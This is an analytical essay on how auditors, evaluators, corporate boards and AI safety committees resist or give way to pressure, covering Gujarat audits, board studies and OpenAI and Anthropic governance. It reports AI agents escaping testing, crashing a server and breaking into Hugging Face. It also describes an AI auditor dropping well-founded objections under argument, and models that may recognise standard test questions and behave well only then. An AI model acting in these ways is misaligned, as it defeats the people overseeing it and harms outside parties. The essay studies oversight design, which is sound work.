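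The game makes rotation look easier than it is. Players met a random, anonymous partner every round, whereas a real company can find out who its new reviewer is and may deal with them for years. Officials in the game also had nothing to learn, so replacing them lost no expertise. Abbink compared his rotation sessions with data from earlier sessions of the same game, so differences between the groups of students could also have affected the result.

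Restaurant inspections in Florida suggest that rotation can help even when bribery isn't the problem. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18 per cent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They allowed for differences in strictness between inspectors, and concluded that inspectors are probably more attentive the first time they see a restaurant.

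If the previous inspector had listed ten violations, a new one would list eleven or twelve, though some of the extra violations may be trivial. An inspector also doesn't need months of preparation for a first visit to a kitchen, whereas a new reviewer of a complicated AI system may pay more attention than the previous reviewer and still understand less. The Florida result therefore applies best to checks that a competent newcomer can do from a good record, such as confirming that an AI agent stayed within its permissions.

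### Outside evaluators of AI systems

Comparing these auditors with outside evaluators of AI is an argument by analogy. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned evaluators to AI developers and measured the effect, and a model's safety is much harder to measure than the pollution in waste water. But the incentives are similar enough to justify asking which parts of the Gujarat package AI evaluation has.

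Developers can pay a company to test their models, which resembles the old system in Gujarat. They can also give access to an evaluator funded by other sources. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has said it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute are publicly funded and have tested models before release with the developers' agreement.

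| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Repeat tests by someone else | Reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformed audits in Gujarat | Random draw | Central pool | After a fifth of visits | Bonus in the second year |
| Paid contractor | Developer | Developer | Only if the developer allows it | Reputation |
| Non-profit that refuses fees | Developer, by granting access | Mainly donors | Only if others get access | Reputation |
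| Government body with voluntary access | Developer, by agreeing to the tests | Taxpayers | Only if others get access | Reputation |

An evaluator that refuses fees has one less reason to be lenient, but if it needs unreleased models for its research, it can still lose access by being too critical, just as an auditor can lose a client. The developer needn't make the threat explicit. If it invites a different evaluator after a harsh report, others will notice. Public funding has the same limitation when access is voluntary, and it also exposes the evaluator to political pressure.

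The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers that sign it to bring in independent outside evaluators for many of the most capable models. This makes an audit more likely, but the developer normally still appoints the evaluators, like the Gujarat plants that chose their own auditors.

Even compulsory audits can miss the worst cases. About 30 per cent of the plants in the Gujarat trial didn't submit a report in a given year, despite the threat of closure. Duflo and colleagues suspect that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were the ones that didn't submit. A developer could similarly avoid scrutiny if it can choose which models to submit, or submit an early version and release a later one. The rule should therefore specify, before anyone knows the results, which models need testing and when.

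Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI audits. The Gujarat scheme could draw on dozens of audit firms doing a standard job, and more wanted to take part than were needed. Few organisations can test a leading model for biological or cyber dangers, and some may have financial ties to its developer or a rival. An agency could still draw at random from a short list of qualified evaluators. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, and longer assignments would suit AI too.

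Payment is simpler. Developers could contribute to a common fund according to their size, and an agency could pay evaluators a fixed fee from it. The fee would have to cover proper testing. Evaluators would also need guaranteed access, or developers could still punish a strict evaluator with a slow connection, a weak version of the model or too little time.

Repeating the tests might be the easiest part to copy, since a second team can run the same questions on the same version of a model. Suppose an evaluator reports 50 results, of which five are false, and a second team repeats ten at random. The chance of including at least one false result is about 69 per cent. If only one result is false, the chance is just 20 per cent, and the judgement of whether the model is safe to release might depend on that result. The second team should therefore always repeat the few most important results and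 choose the rest at random.

Repeating tests won't reveal a danger that nobody tested for. Two honest experts could also disagree about some of the judgments evaluators make, such as whether a model would really help someone build a weapon. Paying for agreement might then teach evaluators to guess what the second team will conclude.

Someone also has to act on an accurate report. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator actually cut off polluters' electricity. If an evaluator can publish a critical report only after the model is on sale, better incentives may improve the report without changing anything else.

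### AI auditors

AI systems could do some of this work. They have no careers or mortgages to protect, but they can still give in. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a blog post about AI systems that check each other, describes a small experiment with 150 borderline cases, such as whether to certify a model that had performed badly for one group of customers. One AI system defended a decision that the evidence didn't fully support, and another audited it.

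When the first system couldn't reply to the auditor's objections, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. When the system could reply, the auditor dropped its objection without new evidence in about 12 per cent of cases. The auditor often turned the objection into a caveat and approved the decision. A reminder to stay independent cut that rate to 4 per cent. The sample of 25 cases is small. If the true rate of wrong approvals were 12 per cent, a sample of that size would still contain none about one time in 25.

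Strange Loop Canon suggests a rule that would also suit human evaluators. An auditor who objects that something lacks evidence shouldn't approve it until the evidence arrives or the auditor explains why it is no longer needed. The same source acknowledges that a good argument can sometimes change a verdict without new facts, and the rule allows this as long as the auditor writes the argument down.

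AI auditors would also complicate repeat testing. In Gujarat, the colleges could use the same equipment and procedures as the auditors because those procedures worked. If two AI auditors share a blind spot, or a model under test has learned to recognise the standard questions and behave well, the second result will match the first and both will be wrong. A bonus for matching would then go to the evaluators who made the same mistake, and an evaluator who found the problem with a different test would lose money.

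## Statistical studies of corporate boards

A board of directors can dismiss a company's managers, while an auditor can only report on them. The board also hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can refuse large deals. In Germany a separate supervisory board does this work and may examine any company document.

Many directors don't see overseeing the chief executive as their main job. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) describes a questionnaire in which 75 per cent of directors, few of them American, said they set strategy and policy. Only 45 per cent said they oversaw top management, and 26 per cent mentioned hiring and firing.

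Directors also depend on the chief executive for most of what they know. The boards of large American companies met seven or eight times a year in the early 1990s, and their outside directors held more than three directorships each on average. Ravina and Sapienza found that outside directors beat the market when they traded their own companies' shares, but executives on the board did better, presumably because they knew more. Adams and colleagues doubt that a board can detect wrongdoing without auditors, regulators or journalists.

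A chief executive has a reason to withhold information from the board. In a 2007 model by Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, directors who know more give better advice but are also more likely to overrule the chief executive. If the board is too eager to take control, the chief executive tells it less. A somewhat friendlier board can then serve shareholders better, because the chief executive tells it more. A team developing an AI model has a similar reason to withhold information if every doubt it admits to a safety reviewer may delay the launch.

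### Larger and smaller boards

The best-known study of board size, *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (Yermack, 1996), covers 452 large American industrial companies from 1984 to 1991. It measures value by Tobin's Q, roughly the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in the accounts. Companies with smaller boards had a higher Q, even after adjustments for company size, industry and growth prospects. An earlier version, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors* (Yermack, 1994), used 792 companies and found that Q fell as boards grew from four to ten directors and then levelled off.

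The pattern differs for complex companies, such as those with many lines of business or a lot of debt. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), in *Boards*, found that Q rose with board size in complex companies and fell with it in simple ones. Across all companies, very small and very large boards seemed best, but only because the two groups had opposite patterns. The number of outside directors accounted for the difference, perhaps because a complex business needs more kinds of advice.

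Loughran, McDonald and Yang studied what makes a company complicated by counting 53 words, such as "lawsuit" and "derivatives", in over 75,000 annual reports from 1995 to 2022. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (2025), larger boards were associated with lower company value on average. They were associated with higher value where the complexity lay in accounting, hedging or the company's structure, but with lower value where it lay in finance. The researchers think larger boards are better at giving advice and smaller ones at close monitoring.

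These are all correlations, and companies choose their own boards. A struggling company might add directors to get help, and its large board would then be a result of its troubles. Adams and colleagues also point out that two companies can each have the best board for their own circumstances. The one with harder problems may need more directors and still perform worse, so cutting its board to match the other's would harm it.

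A German law lets researchers get around part of this difficulty. Since 1976, companies with more than 10,000 employees have needed at least 16 supervisory directors, while those with 2,000 to 10,000 have needed only 12. *Does Board Size Matter?* (Jenter, Schmid and Urban, 2023) compared companies on either side of the 10,000-employee threshold. Just above it, return on assets was two to three percentage points lower and Tobin's Q was about 0.20 lower. For a company with €10 billion of assets, that would mean €200 million to €300 million less profit a year and about €2 billion less market value.

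A second comparison, of companies before and after the law took effect, found a smaller drop in Q of 0.04 to 0.10 and a fall in return on assets of 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points. Both samples were small, with 67 companies in the main one and 38 affected companies in the other. Some companies might have kept their workforce below 10,000 to avoid the larger board, though Jenter and colleagues found no sign of it. The result is fairly good evidence against forcing a board of 12 to expand to 16, but it is little evidence on whether a safety panel should have three members or seven.

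### What company value leaves out

A company's value is a poor measure of whether its directors resist persuasion, because a board can raise that value by giving good advice and lower it by refusing something profitable but dangerous. Adams (2017), in *Boards, and the Directors Who Sit on Them*, notes that banks with more independent boards did worse in the financial crisis. Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) suggested that this was partly because such boards had raised more new capital during the crisis, which cost existing shareholders money but made the banks' lenders safer. A safety panel that blocked a lucrative AI model could look like a failure by the same measure.

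The dismissal of failing executives is a closer test, because the person the board has to judge is also the one most able to influence it. Yermack found that chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs for poor performance when the board was small. This is consistent with the idea that a larger panel is harder to win over, because the chief executive stays if the board does nothing, so the critics have to win a majority.

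Suppose each director has a 40 per cent chance of concluding that a failing chief executive should go, independently of the others. A majority of a five-member board will agree 32 per cent of the time, and a majority of a fifteen-member board only 21 per cent. Before enlarging a safety committee, a company should therefore consider what happens if the committee doesn't reach a majority. Extra members can make a bad release less likely if the committee has to approve it, but more likely if the committee has to vote to stop it.

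Jenter and colleagues found no evidence that the larger German boards dismissed fewer chief executives, although their estimates were imprecise. Dismissals are hard to identify because companies often announce that a failed executive is leaving for family reasons. A dismissal can also be a mistake, made under pressure from shareholders who have misunderstood the business.

In 1996 Mark Beasley compared 75 American companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar companies that had not. The fraudulent companies had a smaller share of outside directors and tended to have larger boards. In 2005 Agrawal and Chadha compared 159 companies that had corrected their published earnings with similar companies that had not, and found no relation between corrections and board independence. But corrections were less common where the board or its audit committee included an independent director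 with financial expertise.

Both studies could count only misconduct that someone discovered. The expertise result is still useful for AI because it suggests that a reviewer's independence may matter less than their ability to understand the evidence. A safety panel of entirely independent people might still need someone who can tell when a test doesn't measure what the developer says it does.

### Friends, appointees and outsiders

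Most rules count directors as independent if they have no job with the company, no family tie to the chief executive and no significant business with either. Directors who pass this test seem to behave differently in some ways. In a 1988 study, Weisbach found that chief executives' departures were more closely tied to poor performance when outsiders dominated the board. But after reviewing the wider research, Adams calls the evidence that the usual measures of independence matter "inconclusive".

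The usual measures of board independence may miss friendship. In 2009 Hwang and Kim examined the boards of America's hundred largest companies from 1996 to 2005. They treated a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two had several links, such as a shared university, home region, military service or mutual acquaintance. By the usual definition, 87 per cent of boards were independent, but only 62 per cent were when social ties counted too.

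The boards that passed both tests paid chief executives less and tied their pay and jobs more closely to performance. Hwang and Kim's measure is crude, because two people from the same university may never have met. Some shared backgrounds could also help a director understand the business.

Business favours can create similar ties between people who are formally outsiders. Adams and colleagues describe research by Fahlenbrach and others on pairs of companies whose chief executives sat on each other's boards. The companies' performance fell after they formed these links, possibly because each executive had a reason to be lenient with the other. AI laboratories that reviewed each other's models would need to watch for the same mutual leniency.

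In 2014, Coles, Daniel and Naveen classified directors by whether they had joined the board before or after the chief executive took office. They called the later arrivals "co-opted", on the theory that directors feel some loyalty to whoever was in charge when they were appointed. Chief executives whose boards had a larger co-opted share were less likely to be dismissed for poor performance and were paid more. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive predicted strict oversight better than the share of all independent directors.

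In 2015 Khanna, Kim and Lu found that fraud was more likely, and its detection less likely, at companies where the chief executive had appointed more of the other top executives and directors. Links through education, earlier jobs or clubs made no clear difference. The power to appoint people seems to matter more than such links, at least for fraud.

Boards may also be friendly because the chief executive has performed well. In a 1998 model by Hermalin and Weisbach, such a chief executive becomes hard to replace and can bargain for a less demanding board. Suppose a chief executive doubles a company's profits and then helps choose four new directors. If they keep the chief executive after a bad year, the old directors might have done the same, because one bad year is weak evidence against someone with that record. The study of co-opted directors can adjust for past performance, but not for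 everything a board knows about its chief executive.

Researchers can get closer to identifying a cause when something other than the chief executive's wishes changes the board. In 2010 Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas used the American reforms that followed the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. The new rules required every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent. Companies that already complied had little to change, while many others had to bring in outsiders, so the researchers could compare changes in performance between companies that the rules affected differently.

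On average, the additional outsiders made little difference. They improved performance where information about the company was easy to obtain and worsened it where information was hard to obtain. The researchers judged this difficulty partly by how many financial analysts followed the company and how closely their forecasts agreed. An outsider can learn a good deal about a supermarket chain from public sources, but may have to rely on what managers say about an obscure biotechnology company.

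Adams objects that the reforms also changed how board committees worked and may have altered boards in ways that are harder to measure. Companies that had not complied before the reforms may also have been unusual. But the result makes sense, and it is discouraging for outside directors of AI companies, who usually can't learn from public sources what an unreleased model does. They would probably need their own technical staff and direct access to test results for their independence to be of much use.

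Laboratory experiments avoid the problem that companies choose their own boards, and those that Adams and colleagues review had more favorable results for outsiders. Gillette and others put informed insiders and uninformed outsiders together on simulated boards. Including outsiders made bad decisions less likely, and in a later experiment boards controlled by outsiders made the most efficient choices. However, the players had a simple problem with known rewards and didn't have to learn how a company worked.

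### How long directors stay

Term limits for directors, like auditor rotation, trade experience for a fresh look. In *Zombie Board*, Huang and Hilary (2018) found that company value and profits rose with the board's average length of service and then fell. The quality of acquisitions, financial reporting and executive pay decisions followed the same pattern. They suggest that directors learn on the job, but that the harm from entrenchment eventually outweighs the benefit of that learning.

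Companies with stable management may keep their directors longer, so Huang and Hilary also looked at sudden deaths of outside directors, which companies do not choose. Share prices tended to rise when a death moved the board's average service towards the level that appeared best, and to fall when it moved the average away. This makes a causal explanation more plausible, although sudden deaths are rare and investors' first reactions can be wrong.

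Long service sometimes helps with the work that term limits are supposed to protect. In 2015 Dou, Sahgal and Zhang found that independent directors with at least 15 years on the same board attended more meetings and sat on more committees. Companies with more of these directors paid their chief executives less, were more willing to dismiss them for poor performance and were less likely to misreport earnings deliberately. Beasley had also found less fraud where outside directors had served longer. However, directors who got on badly with management may have left long before their fifteenth year, or directors may have stayed longer at well-run companies because serving there was pleasant.

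Britain's corporate governance code treats more than nine years on a board as a sign that a director may no longer be independent, though a company can explain why it disagrees. A term limit removes the directors who have had longest to grow friendly with the chief executive. But if directors feel loyal to whoever was in charge when they joined, it also removes those who owe the chief executive least. If one director on a board of nine is replaced each year, then five years after a new chief executive takes over, most of the board will have joined under that person. If directors stayed for 15 years instead, this would take a little over eight years.

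An AI company could avoid much of this by letting someone outside management choose the replacements, or by limiting the chief executive's time in office as well. Long service is probably easiest to justify where a reviewer has to remember earlier promises and warnings. Someone who sat through the last three release decisions can notice that a "temporary" exception has become permanent, while a newcomer would need detailed minutes to see it.

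### A chief executive with an AI adviser

Generative AI could leave directors better or worse informed. Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* that directors could use it to search company data and find questions that management hasn't raised. But executives could use it to find the weak points in a proposal and rehearse their answers before the meeting. That preparation might improve the proposal or only make it harder to question.

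*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025), a working paper revised in August 2026, presents a mathematical model in which a chief executive sometimes meets a problem too hard to solve alone. Directors could help, but asking them reveals that the chief executive couldn't solve it, and a tough board will then look for a replacement. The chief executive can ask an AI system in private, which gives a second chance at the answer without that risk.

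Suppose keeping the job is worth 6 units to the chief executive, and solving the problem earns a bonus of 5. The board can solve it 60 per cent of the time, so its help is worth 3 units. The chief executive will ask for help if the risk of dismissal is at most 50 per cent, because the expected loss is then no more than 3 units. If an AI system can solve 20 per cent of such problems, the board's advantage shrinks to 40 percentage points, worth 2 units, and the chief executive will ask only if the risk is at most a third.

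Shareholders in the model want to hear about problems, so they choose a friendlier board. This makes the chief executive's job safer, and a chief executive with a safer job will do the same work for a smaller bonus. But a smaller bonus also makes the board's help less valuable, so the board has to become even friendlier.

| | Board solves the problem | AI solves it | Bonus | Highest dismissal risk at which the chief executive still asks |
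|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | – | 5.0 | 50% |
| Chief executive has AI | 60% | 20% | 4.2 | 28% |
| Both have AI | 80% | 20% | 4.2 | 42% |

In the last row, AI improves the board's advice by the same 20 points that it offers the chief executive, but fully restoring the original level of oversight would require considerably more help for the board. The chief executive in this example gains nothing overall because lower pay cancels out the greater job security. The company loses because it keeps weaker chief executives. If AI also makes the chief executive better at the job, the company may gain on balance, but Ferreira and Li still predict weaker oversight.

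They also find that giving the board AI to discover problems for itself makes no difference. Shareholders have already made the board friendly enough for the chief executive to report them, so the board learns nothing extra. This conclusion depends on the assumption that chief executives report problems to a friendly board. Real executives hide problems from boards that expected to hear about them, and in those cases the independent access that Larcker and colleagues describe could be valuable.

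The model leaves out most of the ways people influence a board. It treats the directors as one person, so nobody can win over a majority or isolate a dissenter, and it doesn't let the chief executive mislead the board about the problem. It also assumes that the board gives better advice than the AI system. If AI became the better adviser, the chief executive would stop asking the board, and directors would lose one of their few clues about who was struggling.

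Ferreira and Li predict that, as chief executives get better AI, boards will become less independent, dismissals rarer and performance pay lower. Nobody appears to have tested these predictions. Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't wouldn't be enough, because AI may also make the rest of the workforce more productive, which could affect the board and the chief executive's pay. A proper test would need something that changed the chief executive's use of AI and nothing else.

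Some evidence supports the first step in the argument. Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which people with access to an AI answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions, got a smaller share of them right and felt more confident. However, they didn't have to answer to a board or risk losing a job. An AI company could run a more relevant test on its own staff by giving some development teams a private AI adviser before others and counting how often each team took an unsolved safety problem to a human reviewer.

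## Cases from AI companies and government evaluators

Few boards have tried to stop an AI company from doing something, so nobody can calculate how such attempts usually end. Some of the cases are unusually well documented because the people involved later testified under oath. A case can show that a safeguard failed, and sometimes how, but not how often that happens or whether a larger or differently chosen board would have done better. Public cases also overrepresent open conflict, because reporters are less likely to find out when a director quietly talks a chief executive into a delay.

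### OpenAI's board in November 2023

At the start of that month OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were outsiders. A majority required four votes, and the motion to dismiss Altman got exactly four, from Sutskever and the three outsiders, so any one of them could have prevented the dismissal.

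| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2023 | Four directors vote to dismiss Altman |
| 17 November | The board announces the dismissal and makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman loses the chair and resigns |
| 19 November | Emmett Shear, an outsider, replaces Murati |
| 20 November | Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offers Altman and Brockman jobs. Staff sign a letter threatening to follow them. Sutskever signs too |
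| 21 November | OpenAI announces a deal for Altman's return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo |
| March 2024 | A law firm completes its review, and Altman rejoins the board |

*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* gives the date of the vote and puts the number of signatures in the revolt at over 750, which was nearly the whole staff.

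Before Altman's dismissal, Sutskever had thought about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he discussed them with the three outside directors, and then D'Angelo, or perhaps all three, asked him to collect screenshots as evidence. The resulting document was 52 pages long and began with the accusation that Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying.

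The outsiders needed this help because they knew little about the company. Toner testified that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board not being well informed, as Robertson and Lopatto reported from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She also said that the dismissal resulted from a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty, rather than from any single act.

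The board relied on insiders for evidence, which left it exposed when they wavered. Murati had supplied some of the material, and she privately supported the decision while talking to Altman about his return. Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal within three days. The board had published one vague sentence about candour, and the two people best placed to explain it to the staff would no longer defend it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had failed to be candid about, and called the dismissal "amateur city" (*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*).

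### What the dismissal was about

Altman says there were "misunderstandings". "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Murati's recorded testimony supports the directors. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her complaint that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite".

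These witnesses testified more than two years later, and several had something at stake. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and Murati had founded a competitor. But they gave broadly the same account, and Sutskever's account was partly against his own interest.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board and found a breakdown in trust between him and the old board. Stokel-Walker notes that it did not find that worries about AI safety had prompted the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. OpenAI published only a summary, and the board that commissioned the review was formed under the deal that brought Altman back.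 As in Gujarat's old pollution audits, the party under review paid for the report, though none of this is a reason to think the lawyers were dishonest.

The crisis had some bearing on safety, although people often cite the finding to show that it had none. McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of a model called GPT-4 Turbo, and a board that can't trust what its chief executive tells it about a launch can't oversee the safety of that launch. Even if the directors had no particular danger in mind, they may have lost the means of finding out about one.

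### Why the decision did not hold

The board had full legal power to dismiss Altman. Neither investors nor staff had a vote in the non-profit that controlled the company. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the three outsiders were a majority of the four remaining directors and could have refused to give way.

But OpenAI's value lay mostly in people who could leave. Microsoft's offer of jobs and ample computing power to anyone who resigned made the employees' threat to leave believable. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale at a valuation of about $86 billion, which a collapse would have ruined. To keep their decision, the directors would have had to risk the company it was meant to protect.

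Sutskever's reversal is hard to classify as either persuasion or pressure. He voted to reinstate Altman, yet told the court in 2026 that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Nobody seems to have persuaded him that he had been wrong about Altman. Instead, he changed his estimate of what the dismissal would do. He didn't want OpenAI destroyed, and by 20 November that looked like a real possibility. The threat against OpenAI that moved him might also have moved a director with no personal stake.

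The outsiders did win some concessions. D'Angelo kept a seat, Altman and Brockman stayed off the first new board, and Altman accepted an investigation. Altman's supporters would add that the staff corrected a hasty decision by directors who couldn't explain themselves, and they may be right. The case shows that the employees could overturn the board, but not whether they should have.

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an outside council of eight to advise it on the ethics of AI. One member was Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank. Thousands of employees signed a petition against her appointment, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. The council had no power to block anything, so dissolving it changed no decisions. But the case shows how easily a company can remove an overseer that exists only because the company finds it useful.

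Advisers can also apply pressure by leaving. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced in June 2022 that it would develop Taser-armed drones for schools. Its ethics board had recently voted against a narrower trial with police, and Axon had not consulted the board about schools. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations were more effective than the vote, but a board can apply this kind of pressure only once.

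### Who can stop a release at OpenAI now

In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of it and can appoint and remove all of its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power is in an agreement that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, so an official outside the company can hold the company to it, which nobody could do for the directors of 2023.

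The committee already had some of this power. In a statement on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The chief executive still makes ordinary release decisions, so the committee has to step in to change one.

It has apparently done so. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up a model "many other times". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging in a review of how well the company has kept its promises. Lopatto and Field also reported the formal delays from the courtroom. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

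This is the best public evidence that a board committee at an AI company has used its authority and had its decision followed, but the evidence is limited. Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long, or how many it let through. A lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that a delay of a few days mattered little to them. A refusal that cost the company billions would be a harder test of the committee's authority.

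Critics mostly doubt that the foundation is separate enough from the company. When Not For Private Gain wrote its review, everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's. The foundation had the power to remove the company's directors, but its board members would mostly have been voting on their own removal. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who recently joined both boards, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

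The committee also has few publicly visible resources. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of staff hired to support their oversight, though the foundation had hired people to give away money. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field, but they work for the company that the committee oversees.

Escapes by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026 show why that matters. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity by AI agents with one of the company's own tests, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told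 the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody had, the committee's authority to halt things was irrelevant, because it had no decision to review.

The standard the committee has to apply was also incomplete. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists no specific safeguards for models at the highest level of danger, "Critical", and OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the first Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. The company had devised stronger safeguards by then, but overseers who must judge a safeguard and the standard for it at the same time, with a launch approaching, are easier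 to persuade than overseers who settled the standard a year earlier.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

OpenAI answered some of these complaints in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the safety committee. Christiano helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. He will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He can therefore hear what the company's directors hear without sharing their duty to its shareholders. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general a second director who sat only on the foundation's board, and his appointment appears to fulfill that promise about a month before the deadline.

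A strict rule against past ties would have excluded him, and the committee would have lost his technical expertise.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He thinks that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to make that risk acceptable. He doesn't sound like someone chosen for agreeing with management. He says that his joining neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify, which is also a good way to judge his appointment. One sceptical expert improves a committee's understanding, but he has only one vote and may still need an ally.

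### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026, is also a public benefit corporation. Two small groups choose its seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects four of them. The company's seven founders together control 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors.

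The trust's majority is less secure than it appears from those numbers. One of its four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trust appoints someone to that seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes this rule based on a TechCrunch report.

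| Seats on the board | Who fills them | Who can block the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | Nobody, under the reported rules |
| One, "designated" | The trust | The nominating committee, which can send it to a staff vote |
| Three | Shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% | Nobody, if most of the founders agree |

The trust and the founders can each count on three seats, so whoever holds the designated seat could decide a dispute between them. The nominating committee, which can challenge the trust, includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the founders. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL.

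The staff vote may be a sensible defence against a trust that strays from its purpose. It also gives a formal role to employees, and OpenAI's employees overturned its board. Suppose the trustees wanted a new director who would vote to delay a profitable model, and a nominating committee objected and referred the choice to the staff. Employees who owned a lot of stock would be deciding whether to delay their own gains. They might choose well, since many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI. But the trustees' lack of a financial stake would no longer protect the decision.

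Vacancies can weaken the trust even without a dispute. In October one of its four seats on the board was empty, which left three directors elected by the trust and three others, including the chief executive. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), reports that the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. While the seat was empty, the trust's directors could not outvote the other three.

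A majority of the seven founders, four people, controls the 50.1 per cent. If the founders can't form a majority, their shares follow the votes of ordinary shareholders. Three trustees are a majority of the trust, whether it has four members or five. If the trust decides by simple majority, four founders and three trustees can choose the whole board of a company that expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, apart from any staff vote on the designated seat. Outsiders can't check the trust's voting rule because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement.

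### How the trustees are chosen, and what could change

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In late October there were four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Because the trustees choose their successors, management doesn't control the appointments. But if the trustees grew too friendly with the company, they would also be the ones choosing the people who were supposed to correct that.

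The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, had left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports the move without suggesting anything improper, and the company may have just wanted someone it had come to respect. But a trustee who is not allowed to profit from the company's shares can still take a senior job there. Some regulators make officials wait a year or two before joining a company they oversaw, and a similar rule would remove most of the temptation with little downside.

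Under the October charter, the trust's special share could be converted into an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholder agreed. According to the analyst loops, the unpublished trust agreement presumably also lets some very large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose if the trust's share passed to someone else.

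The founders' control will lapse once most of them have left. The board will then divide into three groups, each serving three-year terms and standing for election in a different year. A hostile investor would need to win two annual elections to replace a majority.

Anthropic's filing defends the founders' votes by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The more general defence is that investors in such a valuable company will push for faster releases, and somebody has to be able to ignore them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that the structure could protect long-term research, but objects that it leaves decisions about safety and access to a small group for years. Kevin Frazier, the AI law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

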